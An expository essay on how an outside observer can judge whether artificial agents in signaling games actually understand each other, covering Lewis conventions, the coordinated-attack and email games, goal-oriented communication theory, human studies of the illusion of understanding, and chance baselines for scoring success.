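# Judging from outside whether artificial agents understand each other

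## The signaling game, and who sees what in it

A signaling game is a simple model of communication between two agents that see different things. In one room, an agent sees a light that is either red or green and sends one of two signals, "zo" or "ku", to an agent in another room. The second agent cannot see the light. It responds to the signal by pressing one of two switches, left or right. One switch goes with red and the other with green. If the switch matches the light, each agent earns a point; if not, each loses one. Neither agent has been told what "zo" and "ku" stand for, or which switch goes with which color. Suppose they earn the point every time after some practice. Do they understand each other, and who can tell?

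Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, used a game of this shape to study artificial agents whose only common observations are the signal and the reward. (Their receiver opens or closes a single switch; two switches are easier to keep apart in prose.)

The agent at the light is the sender, the agent at the switches is the receiver, and the color is the state. An agent's interpretation of a signal is the state or action it associates with that signal. For example, a sender that sends "zo" when the light is red interprets "zo" as red, and a receiver that presses left on "zo" interprets it as left. Feedback is any information an agent gets about whether an exchange succeeded, such as the points. An external observer is someone outside the exchange who can record what happens in both rooms.

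### Lewis's game and what became of it

The signaling game comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which defends the idea that words have their meanings by convention against W. V. Quine's attack. If conventions are agreements, people need a language in which to agree on their first language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) mentions Bertrand Russell's joke about speechless elders meeting in parliament to decide what to call a cow. Lewis answered this problem by showing that signals can acquire a settled use without any agreement, provided that the parties want the same outcome and each can adjust to what the other does.

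His best-known case is Paul Revere's lantern code. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming but can do little about it, while Revere can raise the defenses but sees only the church tower. One lantern means the army is coming by land, and two mean by sea. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith reduce the arrangement to two rules. The sender's rule maps each state to a sign, and the receiver's rule maps each sign to an act. Together, the rules map states to acts, and the payoffs depend only on which act is taken in which state.

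With a red or green light, one fixed sender and one fixed receiver, the sender has four possible rules: "zo" for red and "ku" for green, the reverse, always "zo", or always "ku". The receiver also has four, which makes sixteen pairs of rules. If left goes with red, exactly two pairs earn the point every time, one using "zo" for red and the other using "ku". Two more pairs fail every time, and the remaining twelve succeed in half the rounds if the colors are equally common. The game favors neither of the two perfect pairs, and each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can do better by changing its own rule alone.

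There are also equilibria in which the agents exchange signals but communicate nothing. If the sender sends "zo" whatever it sees, the receiver may as well ignore the signal, and if the receiver ignores the signal, the sender gains nothing by varying it. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out, such a signal carries no information in Claude Shannon's sense, because it doesn't change the probabilities of the states. So a stable pattern of sending and pressing doesn't prove that the agents are communicating.

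Lewis required much more of a convention than that it be an equilibrium. His first, rough definition describes a convention as a regularity in behavior in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform provided the others do. In one of his examples, the telephone company in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents settled on a rule that the original caller rang back while the other party waited. The opposite rule would have worked nearly as well. His refined definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, requires that some other regularity could have worked instead. It also requires the conditions to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

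That is a demanding standard for a pair of small neural networks. Lewis wrote that a child who conforms to a language without any reason for conforming is not party to its convention, and most artificial agents are surely in the child's position. Another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, made the game useful for studying them in 1996 by dropping both common knowledge and rational choice. He showed that natural selection can produce the same signaling systems in organisms with little or no psychology. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add reinforcement learning and the imitation of successful neighbors to the processes that can stabilize signaling. For artificial agents, then, a convention requires less than Lewis had in mind. It is a stable pairing of signals with states and actions, where a different pairing was possible. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the core of Lewis's account in similar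 terms, as settling on one of several equilibria, and treats common knowledge as part of his fuller definition.

Communication is emergent when artificial agents arrive at such a pairing through their own interaction. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) makes it a defining condition that the symbols have no meaning and no rules of use at the start of a simulation. If two networks exchange continuous vectors, a training signal can flow back through the channel, and the pair amounts to one large network. Only with discrete symbols, such as "zo" and "ku", are there two parties who could misunderstand each other, because each network then learns only from the reward and has no access to the other's internal states.

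### Four rounds, three records

Now let the two agents, A and B, take turns at sending. Left goes with red and right goes with green, though neither agent knows this. Practice has left them with these habits:

- A sends "zo" for red and "ku" for green. On hearing "zo" it presses right, and on hearing "ku" it presses left.
- B sends "ku" for red and "zo" for green. On hearing "zo" it presses left, and on hearing "ku" it presses right.

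Four rounds are enough to put each agent in each role with each color.

| Round | Sender | Light | Signal | Press | Points each | Press, as the sender believes | Light, as the receiver believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | red | zo | left | +1 | right | green |
| 2 | A | green | ku | right | +1 | left | red |
| 3 | B | red | ku | left | +1 | right | green |
| 4 | B | green | zo | right | +1 | left | red |

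In the last two columns, "believes" refers to what each agent would conclude if it assumed that the other uses the signals exactly as it does. This is a natural assumption when nothing contradicts it. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) models similarly trusting agents. In that model, a receiver that gets no feedback assumes its own interpretation is correct and learns from it.

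In round 1, A sees red and sends "zo", B presses left, and they score a point. A itself would press right on "zo", so it concludes that B pressed right and takes the point as evidence that right goes with red. B uses "zo" for green, so it concludes that A saw green and takes the point as evidence that left goes with green. Both therefore believe that right goes with red and left with green, which is the reverse of the actual rule. The other three rounds fit this theory just as well. By the end the agents have not lost a point, but all eight of their beliefs about what the other saw or pressed are false.

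The reward record is much shorter: four rounds, four points each. Anyone who had only that record would call the communication perfect.

The observer, who sees both rooms, can see that B presses left when A sends "zo" in round 1, but A presses right when B sends it in round 4. So in round 1, A sent a signal to which it would have responded with the other switch. The same mismatch occurs in every other round. Kondylidis and colleagues use "intent met" to measure the share of rounds in which the receiver does what the sender would have done on hearing the same signal. Here it is zero out of four. They call a rewarded round of this kind a successful misunderstanding. The observer could detect the mismatch only because the agents swapped roles. If A had done all the sending, there would have been no evidence of how A responds to "zo".

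One could object that A and B haven't misunderstood each other and simply have two one-way codes that both work. "Zo" goes with red and left when A signals to B, which is one of Lewis's two perfect systems, and "ku" goes with red and left when B signals to A, which is the other. The objection is partly right. The agents that Kondylidis and colleagues built keep one tally of what each signal has earned them as senders and a separate tally for when they receive, and they have no explicit theory of their partner. For agents like these, "misunderstanding" means a mismatch between two sets of habits. The mismatch becomes a mistake in the ordinary sense once an agent relies on the code being the same in both directions, for instance to work out which switch goes with which color, as A and B did above.

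The records can also differ in the opposite way, when the signal is understood but the action is wrong. Suppose that A and B share a code in which "zo" calls for a left press, and both wrongly think left goes with green. A sees green and sends "zo", B presses left as A would have done, and both lose a point. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (2013) makes the related point that a correct action does not always come from a truthful signal.

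### What an observer may have that the agents lack

The observer's most basic advantage is seeing both sides of each exchange. A knows the light when it sends and the switch when it receives, but never both in the same round, while the observer can record both. Blythe and Fisch can count successes among agents that never learn whether they succeeded, because the simulation contains both the meaning the sender chose and the one the receiver settled on. What the observer needs to record depends on the task. Planer and Godfrey-Smith distinguish signals that fit an act to a state of the world from signals that fit one agent's act to another's, as when a sender decides what to do and then announces it. In the second case the observer has to record the sender's plan, which is harder to see than a light.

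Four rounds prove very little, and these four prove even less because the light went red, green, red, green and the presses went left, right, left, right. Two agents that ignored the signals and just alternated switches would have produced the same lights, presses and points. A long run with the colors in random order would distinguish them from agents that used the signals. The agents also play many rounds, but each sees only its own half of them. An experimenter sees both halves, and can also erase what the agents have learned and start again. Kondylidis and colleagues repeated each of their experiments 1,000 times.

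An observer who controls the channel can also change the messages. If A sends "zo" and the observer delivers "ku", a receiver that uses the signal will press the other switch, while one that alternates between switches will keep alternating.

Finally, the observer may have access to the agents' internal states. In the agents of Kondylidis and colleagues, these are small tables of past rewards, and the observer can read the interpretation of "zo" directly from them. In a large neural network, they are a great many numbers, and the observer has to work out what the network associates with a signal before making any comparison.

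Often an observer has only transcripts, which leave out most of this. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, explain that researchers mostly study the utterance because it is external and open to analysis, while the meanings on either side of it are internal and hard to measure. The bare transcript of the four rounds reads "zo, ku, ku, zo", with a point each time. Two agents with a fully shared code would have left the same transcript if the light had gone red, green, green, red. So would two agents that guessed right every time by luck, which has a one in sixteen chance over four rounds with two switches. Lazaridou and Baroni add that with more complex agents an observer may not know where one "word" ends and the next begins, or whether a symbol is used the same way in different contexts.

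With a fuller log that includes the lights and the presses, the observer can again see both sides of the exchange. The log may hold thousands of rounds, but only of situations that happened to come up. No log lets the observer change a message and see what follows, or look inside the agents.

### Four things "they are communicating" can mean

A person who has watched A and B and concludes that they are communicating may be claiming any of the following:

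1. Success exceeds chance. The press fits the light more often than it would if the signals carried no information.
2. The messages cause the success. With different signals, or none, the receiver would press differently and the agents would do worse.
3. The interpretations agree. Each agent would respond to a given signal as the other does.
4. The agents know that they agree.

Of these claims, only the strongest includes the one below it, because agents cannot know that they agree unless they do agree. Success above chance does not show that the messages caused it, since a receiver that alternates its presses can succeed without them if the light alternates too. Messages can determine every press and still produce no success, as in the two pairs of rules that fail every time. Agents can also agree completely on their signals and lose every round, if they share a mistake about the switches.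 If a long random run and some altered messages ruled out luck and alternation, A and B would satisfy the claims about chance and cause, but their interpretations would still be opposite. The claims therefore need separate tests. Chance also needs a careful definition, because a receiver can do well by always pressing left if the light is usually red.

Philosophers disagree about how much the claim about knowledge matters. Lewis held that convention requires common knowledge. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have attacked that condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Tyler Burge had already raised a related doubt in 1975. Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, although they have no idea that it could have been different. A visitor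 who speaks a second language knows something about their speech that they do not. The observer of the two rooms is in the same position as that visitor, because A and B each see only their own half of the four rounds, and it would look exactly the same to them if they shared a code and right really did go with red.

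## What agents can check about their own understanding

A and B each have one end of a wire and receive only signals and points. To learn what the agents could find out for themselves, an observer can start by listing everything that comes back to each of them after a signal. In other set-ups the list is longer, because the receiver may acknowledge the signal, repeat it back, or point at whatever it took the signal to mean.

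### What comes back after a signal

An acknowledgement reveals the least about whether a signal was understood. Suppose B answers every signal with a beep, which both agents already treat as "received". The beep shows that the signal arrived, but B would beep whether it took "zo" to mean red or green. In human conversation, an acknowledgement can be even less explicit. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), a listener can accept an utterance by letting the next contribution begin.

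Repeating a signal back is a little better. If B returns "zo", A can check that the signal arrived unchanged. But the two could repeat each other's signals perfectly while using "zo" for opposite colors. A paraphrase is a harder test, because the listener has to put the meaning into other words. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) give the example of a listener who asks whether the speaker means the small metal thing shaped like an L. A and B can't do this, because they have only two signals and a paraphrase requires other words that both already share.

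People who share a whole language can still misjudge whether they have been understood. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau, Geipel and colleagues, 2022) describes a phone call in which Y. Bassok tried to reserve a ticket through a travel agent. She asked for his first initial and last name. He said "Y", and she replied that she needed it for the reservation, as if he had asked "why". He then told her that Y was his initial and spelled his surname letter by letter. She replied "OK", but made the ticket out to Y. Bass, apparently because she had heard the last two letters as "OK". Bassok caught the first misunderstanding because her reply didn't fit what he had meant, but he missed the second because "OK" was exactly what he expected to hear.

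Pointing gives more direct evidence of an interpretation. If B could hold up a green card whenever it heard "zo", and A could see the card, A would find out in one round that they use the signal differently. Some doubt would remain, because B could be indicating the card or its shape rather than its color. This hardly matters when the only options are red and green, but the doubt grows with the number of things a signal could be about. Watching the partner work can also reveal misunderstandings. In the experiment in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004), a director told a builder how to assemble Lego models, and some directors could see the builder's workspace. These directors could see a wrong brick being placed and change the instruction mid-sentence.

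What an agent can work out from a reward depends on what it already knows. If A were certain that left goes with red, it could infer from earning a point when the light is red that B had pressed left. Since A isn't certain, it can't tell whether B pressed left and left goes with red, or B pressed right and right goes with red. More options make failures less informative. With ten switches, a sender that knows the correct one can identify the receiver's press from a success, but a failure leaves nine possibilities. If the reward comes as one total after fifty rounds, the agents can't tell which rounds failed.

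### The signal redundancy paradox

If pointing is the best of these checks, why would agents that can point need signals at all? A. D. M. Smith called this difficulty the paradox of signal redundancy. He was criticizing a family of simulations of language evolution in which the hearer received each signal together with its meaning. Smith (2005) objects in *Stable communication through dynamic language* that agents then have no reason to spend time and energy learning the signals, because the hearer already has the meaning.

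Blythe and Fisch extend the paradox from utterances to feedback. A receiver that can show what it understood, or a sender that can show what it meant, must already have a convention for that meaning. This kind of feedback therefore can't explain how the first convention arose.

That is a serious problem for a theory of how communication begins, but less so for a pair that has some slow or occasional way of pointing and wants an easier one. A parent can point at a dog today and talk about it tomorrow, when it is out of sight. Blythe and Fisch allow for this, and say they don't deny that feedback plays a role in everyday conversation or in language acquisition.

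Another reply doesn't depend on pointing. Vervet monkeys have different calls for different predators, and no monkey has to explain what its call meant. A monkey that reacts in the wrong way may get eaten. Analyses of such calls can describe what the signaler does and how the receiver reacts without referring to internal meanings. Blythe and Fisch answer that predation communicates failure to the receiver at least as forcefully as pointing, so the paradox applies here too. That doesn't seem to follow, because the paradox is about conventions that must already exist, and a leopard's attack carries information without any prior agreement with the leopard. Their answer has more force against a simulation that rewards agents for matching interpretations with no consequence in the simulated world, because the programmer has to compare the two meanings before giving the reward.

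So a reward from the environment needs no prior language, but it confirms only the outcome. Any pair of interpretations that leads to the correct press earns the same point, which is how A and B could score four out of four with opposite codes. Smith's own solution, in *The inferential transmission of language* (2005), is to have hearers infer a word's meaning from the various contexts in which it appears, without feedback on whether they inferred correctly.

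### Two generals and the last messenger

If messages can get lost, two agents cannot be sure that they both know what they have agreed, even if they share a language. The classic case is the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalized in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

Two generals, North and South, camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. At the start, neither plans to attack. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

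1. North sends word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. South now knows the plan, but North doesn't know that South knows.
2. South sends an acknowledgement, which also gets through. North now knows that South knows, but South can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived.
3. North acknowledges the acknowledgement. If this messenger gets through too, South knows that North knows that South knows. North is again in doubt about the last message.

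Every successful trip adds one layer of knowledge, but whoever sent the latest messenger is always unsure of the top layer. More trips don't help. Suppose some plan worked, and consider the last message to arrive before a successful attack. Its sender can't tell whether it arrived, so attacks either way. The other general must then attack without it too, because a correct plan never leaves one general to attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes the message before it, and so on, until the generals attack without any messages. That is impossible because they had no initial plan to attack.

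Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, traced the difficulty to common knowledge, which Lewis had included in his definition of convention. They proved that under any correct protocol, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved, as *Common knowledge revisited* reports, that when communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have become common knowledge without communication. Together, the two results rule out the attack. Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the argument for game theorists and also covers messages with no limit on how long they take to arrive, whose delivery can never become common knowledge either.

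The generals understand each other's words and are unsure only whether their messages arrive. A and B have a wire that never fails, but they are unsure what "zo" stands for. If they acknowledged each other's messages using "zo" and "ku", they would have to interpret those acknowledgements too.

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows that the impossibility can persist even when messages nearly always arrive. Two players each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action brings a gain only if both take it on a good day, and good days are less common than bad ones. A player who takes the risk alone loses more than they would have gained from joint success. One player learns whether the day is good. If it is, that player's computer emails the other's, which automatically confirms, and the computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until an email fails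 to arrive.

Suppose 1% of emails fail, and the informed player has sent the first email but received no confirmation. Either the email was lost (probability 1%), or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (probability 0.99%), so the chance that the other player has heard nothing is slightly over one half. A player who has heard nothing plays safe, since the day is probably bad, so the informed player should play safe too. A player who has received one email but no answer to the confirmation then faces almost the same odds that the other player will play safe, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. If the informed player plays safe on bad days, then in the only equilibrium both players play safe every day, however many emails get through. Even after twenty emails, when both players know that the day is good and that the other knows it, they both play safe.

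Most people would act without common knowledge, and there is a good defense of doing so. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) replaced knowledge with belief of at least some probability *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone assigns it a probability of at least *p*, everyone assigns a probability of at least *p* to the fact that everyone does so, and so on. When *p* is close enough to 1, common *p*-belief can often take the place of common knowledge.

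The generals can reach this level of shared belief with one messenger. Suppose the messenger gets through 99 times in 100 and North asks for no reply. For each general, a joint victory is worth 1, attacking alone is worth −10, and staying in camp is worth 0. North sends the messenger and attacks. South attacks if the messenger arrives and otherwise stays in camp, which is sensible as long as North usually has no attack to announce. North can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, which is better than the 0 from staying in camp. South is certain that North will attack once the messenger arrives. When he does arrive, each general is at least 99% sure that he has, and each can work out that the other is at least that sure, at every level. The plan is worthwhile as long as the loss from a lone attack is less than 99 times the gain from a joint victory.

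Asking for an acknowledgement could ruin this. If North expected one and none came, the chance that South had heard nothing would jump from 1% to just over 50%, and attacking would be worth about −4.5. In the email game, the endless confirmations create the same doubt at every level, so the players never reach common *p*-belief even for *p* = 1/2, however well informed they are at the first few levels.

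This greatly weakens the impossibility theorem as an objection to everyday coordination. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) describes a similarly relaxed standard for conversation, in which people try to establish the mutual belief that the addressee has understood "well enough for current purposes". But the generals' 99% is a delivery rate, which anyone can estimate by counting messengers. A and B would each need the probability that the other agent uses "zo" as they do, which they can't get from their own half of the record.

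### Sensing progress with an unfamiliar partner

An agent may not need that number if it can tell whether it is achieving its goal. Juba and Sudan (2008), in *Universal semantic communication I*, asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully with no common language or background. Their answer covered one kind of goal, getting a powerful computer to solve a problem for a weak one. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) extended it to goals in general.

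The model has a user with a goal, a server that may help, the world around them, and a referee. The referee is in effect an external observer that follows the state of the world and decides whether the interaction achieves the goal. "Sensing" is the user's ability to reproduce the referee's verdict from what the user can see.

Suppose a user receives a bit, 0 or 1, from the world in each round and must print it. One printer prints the bit it is sent, and another prints the opposite. A user who knows which printer it has can print correctly with either one, but no single strategy works with both if the user never learns what was printed. If the user learns from the world after each round whether the page was right, one strategy works with either printer. The user sends the bits unchanged and starts flipping them after the first failure. The two printers are related in the same way as Lewis's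 two perfect codes for red and green.

The general result applies to goals that can still be achieved after early mistakes. Success requires that failures eventually stop and that the referee doesn't put off the verdict forever. A sensing function is a yes-or-no test that the user computes from its own state. Two of its properties matter, and both must hold with probability 1 from any starting state.

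- **Safety:** if the interaction fails to achieve the goal, the test gives "no" infinitely often.
- **Viability:** the test gives "no" only finitely often.

Neither is any use alone. A test that always gives "no" is safe, and one that always gives "yes" is viable. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a single user strategy can achieve the goal with every server in a given class if these conditions hold:

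1. For every server in the class, some candidate strategy has a sensing function that is strongly viable with that server. This means that from some bounded round onward the test gives only "yes", with a probability of at least 2/3.
2. The same sensing function is safe when that strategy meets any server in the class, including those it cannot work with.
3. A program can list all the candidate strategies and compute the sensing function and the bound for each.

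The proof gives a procedure for trial and error. The user adopts the first strategy on the list, allows it a grace period, and moves to the next if the test then gives "no". Safety guarantees that the user eventually drops a strategy that is failing. Viability guarantees that the user eventually settles on one that works, though it may have to try a strategy several times because each try is guaranteed only a 2/3 chance of success. The server must also remain usable after wrong attempts, which rules out a printer that locks up permanently the first time it receives a file in the wrong format.

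The user can make an enormous number of mistakes, growing in proportion to how far down the list the right strategy is. Goldreich and colleagues show that for a natural class of servers no universal strategy does much better. With ten signals for ten states, there are 3,628,800 possible one-to-one codes. An agent that could check each signal separately would need far fewer attempts, but the general theorem doesn't assume that it can. Goldreich and colleagues advise against implementing their solutions as they stand and suggest putting the most likely strategies first.

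A user can also get sensing from its own computation, without observing the world. If it asks a server for the factors of a large number, it can check the answer by multiplying them, however the server behaves. Juba and Sudan's original result relies on much more sophisticated checks of this kind. It covers every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, provided that the server is helpful and powerful enough, and it covers no other problems.

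If A and B's goal is to earn points, the points are an ideal sensing function, and its "yes" has been correct. Goldreich and colleagues identify the meaning of a communication with the goal it achieves, so on their view A and B have nothing left to misunderstand. If the goal is instead to find out which switch goes with red, the points are not safe, because the agents keep earning them even though both have the answer backwards. An observer therefore has to settle what the agents' goal is before deciding whether their feedback is good enough.

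### How well people judge it

Lau and colleagues tested whether people notice when communication fails, using 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers. The members of each pair sat back to back. In each of twelve rounds, the experimenters picked one of four listed meanings at random, and the speaker tried to convey it by saying an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?" The listener chose among the same four meanings, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Both then judged whether the listener had chosen correctly. Afterwards, 120 Americans who knew no Chinese heard the recordings and chose among the same meanings in English.

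| Listeners | Correct | Listeners' own estimate | Speakers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Mandarin speakers | 44% | 85% | 70% |
| Americans who knew no Chinese | 35% | 65% | 50% |

Both groups did better than chance, the Americans presumably from tone of voice. Everyone overestimated how well the listeners did, including speakers who knew that the listener didn't know Chinese. The yes-or-no format may explain part of the gap, because a listener who felt 55% sure of every phrase could reasonably answer "yes" every time. But it doesn't explain all of it, because someone who answers "yes" only when success is more likely than failure should be wrong in fewer than half of those answers. The Mandarin listeners were wrong in 54% of their "yes" answers and the Americans in 62%.

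Comparing judgments of success would have helped the Mandarin pairs less than one might hope. Speaker and listener both believed that they had succeeded 61% of the time, and in 48% of those cases they were both wrong. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.17 for the Mandarin listeners and 0.23 for their speakers. The participants could not ask questions or take turns, though, so the results apply more directly to emails and voicemails than to conversation. Lau and colleagues suspect that the problem also occurs in conversation, and cite a hospital study in which one doctor handed patients over to the next. For 60% of the patients, the incoming doctor had not picked up what the outgoing doctor considered most important, and both thought that the handover had gone well.

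The experimenters knew more than the participants because they had the list of assigned meanings. This knowledge doesn't seem to make outsiders overconfident in the way speakers are. Lau and colleagues describe earlier work by Keysar and Henly in which outsiders who heard a speaker and knew the intended meaning did not overestimate the listener's understanding as the speaker did.

An outsider without the list understands less of a conversation than the people in it. Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989) compared addressees with overhearers in a task of matching spoken descriptions to abstract figures. The overhearers understood less than the addressees, and those who began listening partway through did worse than those who had listened from the start. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark take the result as support for their view that partners build up understanding together. An addressee can stop the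 speaker and ask questions, and the speaker then adjusts the description until the addressee understands it. An overhearer can't ask, and hears a description adjusted for someone else. An observer with only a transcript of two artificial agents is in the same position, and usually doesn't know their language either.

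## Scoring success against chance

An observer who sees both the state and the response can score an exchange without knowing what any signal means. But the score alone is hard to interpret. A pair that succeeds 25% of the time may be guessing among four equally likely states, or it may be most of the way to the best possible success rate for 36 states and only 12 signals. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to define success, find the success rates of guessing and of the best possible code, compare the pair's rate with both, and check whether luck could explain the result.

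### What counts as a success

A common test of emergent communication is the referential game, in which a sender describes an object and a receiver has to identify it. Brandizzi's *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) reviews several versions. In one, the receiver picks the target from a set of candidates, which is easy to score. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) uses a target image and two distractors, so a guesser succeeds one time in three. In another version, the receiver has to reconstruct the target or its attributes, and how often a guesser succeeds depends heavily on the scoring rule. If an object has three attributes with four equally likely values each, a guesser gets all three right 1.6% of the time but at least one right 58% of the time.

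Sometimes "success" describes a whole training run. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) studies games with several pure equilibria and counts a run as successful if it approaches any of them. In one family of these games, every pure equilibrium is a pooling equilibrium, where the sender uses the same signal in every state. The definition is sensible for studying whether learning converges, but a run can meet it without any communication.

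The success rate also depends on when the observer starts counting. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated agents that each draw a signal or act from an urn of labeled balls and, after a success, add another ball with the same label. Barrett's success rate covers every play, including the early guessing. With four states and four signals, 95% of runs had a success rate below 80% after 1,000 plays, but only 22% did after a million. To measure what a pair has learned, an observer should therefore stop the learning and score new exchanges.

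### The floor, the ceiling and the gain

Suppose there are M equally likely meanings and S signals, with S no larger than M. A receiver that ignores the signals is right with probability 1/M whatever it picks, so 1/M is the chance baseline, or floor.

A receiver with a fixed response to each of the S signals has at most S different responses, so it can be right about at most S of the M meanings. The best possible success rate is therefore S/M. Choosing responses at random can't raise it, because that only mixes different fixed rules.

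If *p* is the pair's actual success rate, the gain is the distance from the floor to *p*, divided by the distance from the floor to the ceiling:

G = (p − 1/M) / (S/M − 1/M) = (M·p − 1) / (S − 1)

The second form comes from multiplying the top and bottom by M. Blythe and Fisch use this measure, which they call the communicative gain. One of their examples has 36 meanings and 12 signals. In 36 exchanges, a guesser would succeed once on average and a pair with the best code 12 times, so communication can add up to 11 successes. A pair with a 25% success rate would succeed nine times, eight more than the guesser, so its gain is 8/11, or 0.73.

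Raw success rates can look very poor even when the gain is respectable. For one set of simulations with 55 meanings and 11 signals, Blythe and Fisch plot only the cases with a gain above 0.5, a cutoff they describe as ad hoc. A gain of 0.5 there corresponds to a success rate of 10.9%.

With a red or green light and two signals, the formula becomes G = 2p − 1. Agents that guess have a gain of 0, and the two pairs of rules that fail every time have a gain of −1. A gain too far below 0 to be bad luck is evidence that the response depends on the state, because guessing would have succeeded half the time.

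The formula needs adjusting when there are more signals than meanings. In *How signaling conventions are established* (Cochran and Barrett, 2020), people played a game with two states and six signals. With S = 6, the formula would give a group that succeeded every time a gain of only 0.2. The highest possible success rate is 100% when there are at least as many signals as meanings, so M should replace S.

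A short list of candidates also raises the ceiling. Suppose there are a thousand pictures and two signals, and the receiver has to choose between the target and one random distractor that the sender can't see. The formula S/M would give a ceiling of 0.2%. But if each signal stands for half of the pictures, the distractor belongs to the other half about 50% of the time, and the receiver then knows the answer. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time, so the ceiling is about 75%. If the sender could also see the distractor, and both agents had the pictures in the same fixed order, they could succeed every time by using "zo" for the earlier of the two pictures and "ku" for the later.

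### When silent agents beat 1/M

Suppose four states have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A receiver that ignores the signals and always gives the response for the most common state succeeds 70% of the time. The floor is the best rate a receiver can reach without the signals, which here is that same 70%. An observer who used 25% as the baseline would credit this receiver with a great deal of communication. Guessing each state as often as it occurs also gives too low a baseline, because it succeeds only 52% of the time (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²). With S signals, the ceiling is the sum of the S largest probabilities, so with two signals it is 80%.

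The difference can be even greater with many states. *LazImpa* (2020) trains neural networks to communicate about 1,000 inputs whose frequencies resemble those of words. The second most common input is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. A receiver that always names the most common input is right about 13.4% of the time, compared with 0.1% if all inputs were equally likely.

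Researchers in other fields also leave out this baseline. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) re-examines a method for predicting whether people would like a room to be warmer or cooler, and criticizes the original study for not reporting how well always predicting the most common answer would do. Without that figure, readers can't easily tell whether the method learned about individuals or merely benefited from one answer being more common.

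Agents can also beat 1/M because they expect the same things. Two people at dinner are more likely to be talking about salt than about giraffes, so a listener who missed the word might still guess it. In the Blythe and Fisch model, the agents begin each exchange by assigning a probability to every possible topic. A parameter C, between 0 and 1, measures how much these probabilities vary from one exchange to the next. At C = 0 the agents have no information about the topic, and at C = 1 only one topic is possible in each exchange.

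Assume that both agents have identical expectations and that the receiver ignores the signal. If a topic has probability ρ in a given exchange, the sender picks it with probability ρ, and the receiver independently picks it with probability ρ, so they agree on it with probability ρ². The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. In this model the average of ρ is 1/M and its variance is (C/M)(1 − 1/M). Adding up over all M topics gives:

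Agreement without a message = M × [1/M² + (C/M)(1 − 1/M)] = 1/M + C(1 − 1/M)

For M = 36 and C = 0.05, this is 7.6%, compared with 2.8% for blind guessing. With 12 signals, the gain formula would therefore give a gain of 0.16 to agents that had told each other nothing. Blythe and Fisch avoid this problem by defining the gain relative to C = 0, where only signals can pass information between the agents. An observer scoring exchanges between agents with shared expectations would have to raise the floor above blind guessing. Even 7.6% would be too low, because a receiver that always picked the most likely topic would do better than one that picked topics in proportion to their probabilities. The ceiling would rise as well, since context helps a receiver separate meanings that share a signal.

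Memory can also provide context. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a speaker and a listener play repeated rounds with the same images. Each image is the target once per block, and the listener can see past rounds. With four images, a listener that ignored the speaker and eliminated the block's past targets would have a 1/4 chance of being right in the first round, then 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1. That averages 52%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing at random among all four images.

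If the target were always first in the list of candidates, a receiver could learn to pick it without any message. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* avoids this by shuffling the images. Cochran and Barrett randomized the order of the buttons for every person in every round, and chose symmetrical symbols so that no signal would naturally suggest a particular state.

Extra attempts raise the success rate expected by chance. With four candidates, a random guesser that never repeats a wrong answer succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt, 50% with two and 75% with three. If it can repeat wrong answers, it succeeds 44% of the time with two attempts and 58% with three. Extra turns of conversation don't have this effect unless they include extra guesses. Brandizzi describes a game in which the receiver can ask for more information before choosing, but a receiver that learned nothing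 from the answers would still have only one guess.

Agents do find ways to score without communicating. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* includes simulations without communication in which a receiver moves around a circle with several foraging sites, one of which contains food. In one of the best pairs, the receiver went to the same site every time. In another, it passed through every site near the end of the trial. If any visit to the food counted as a success, this second receiver would score 100% without a signal.

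### Better than chance, but only partly understood

A pair can score far above chance and still be unable to tell some states apart. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three signals. The sender uses two signals interchangeably for state A and the remaining one for both B and C. The receiver always gets A right, but it has to guess when it receives the signal for B and C. If it chooses B with probability *q*, it is right about B with probability *q* and about C with probability 1 − *q*. The success rate is (1 + *q* + 1 − *q*)/3 = 2/3, whatever *q* is. That is twice the chance rate of 1/3 and a gain of 0.5.

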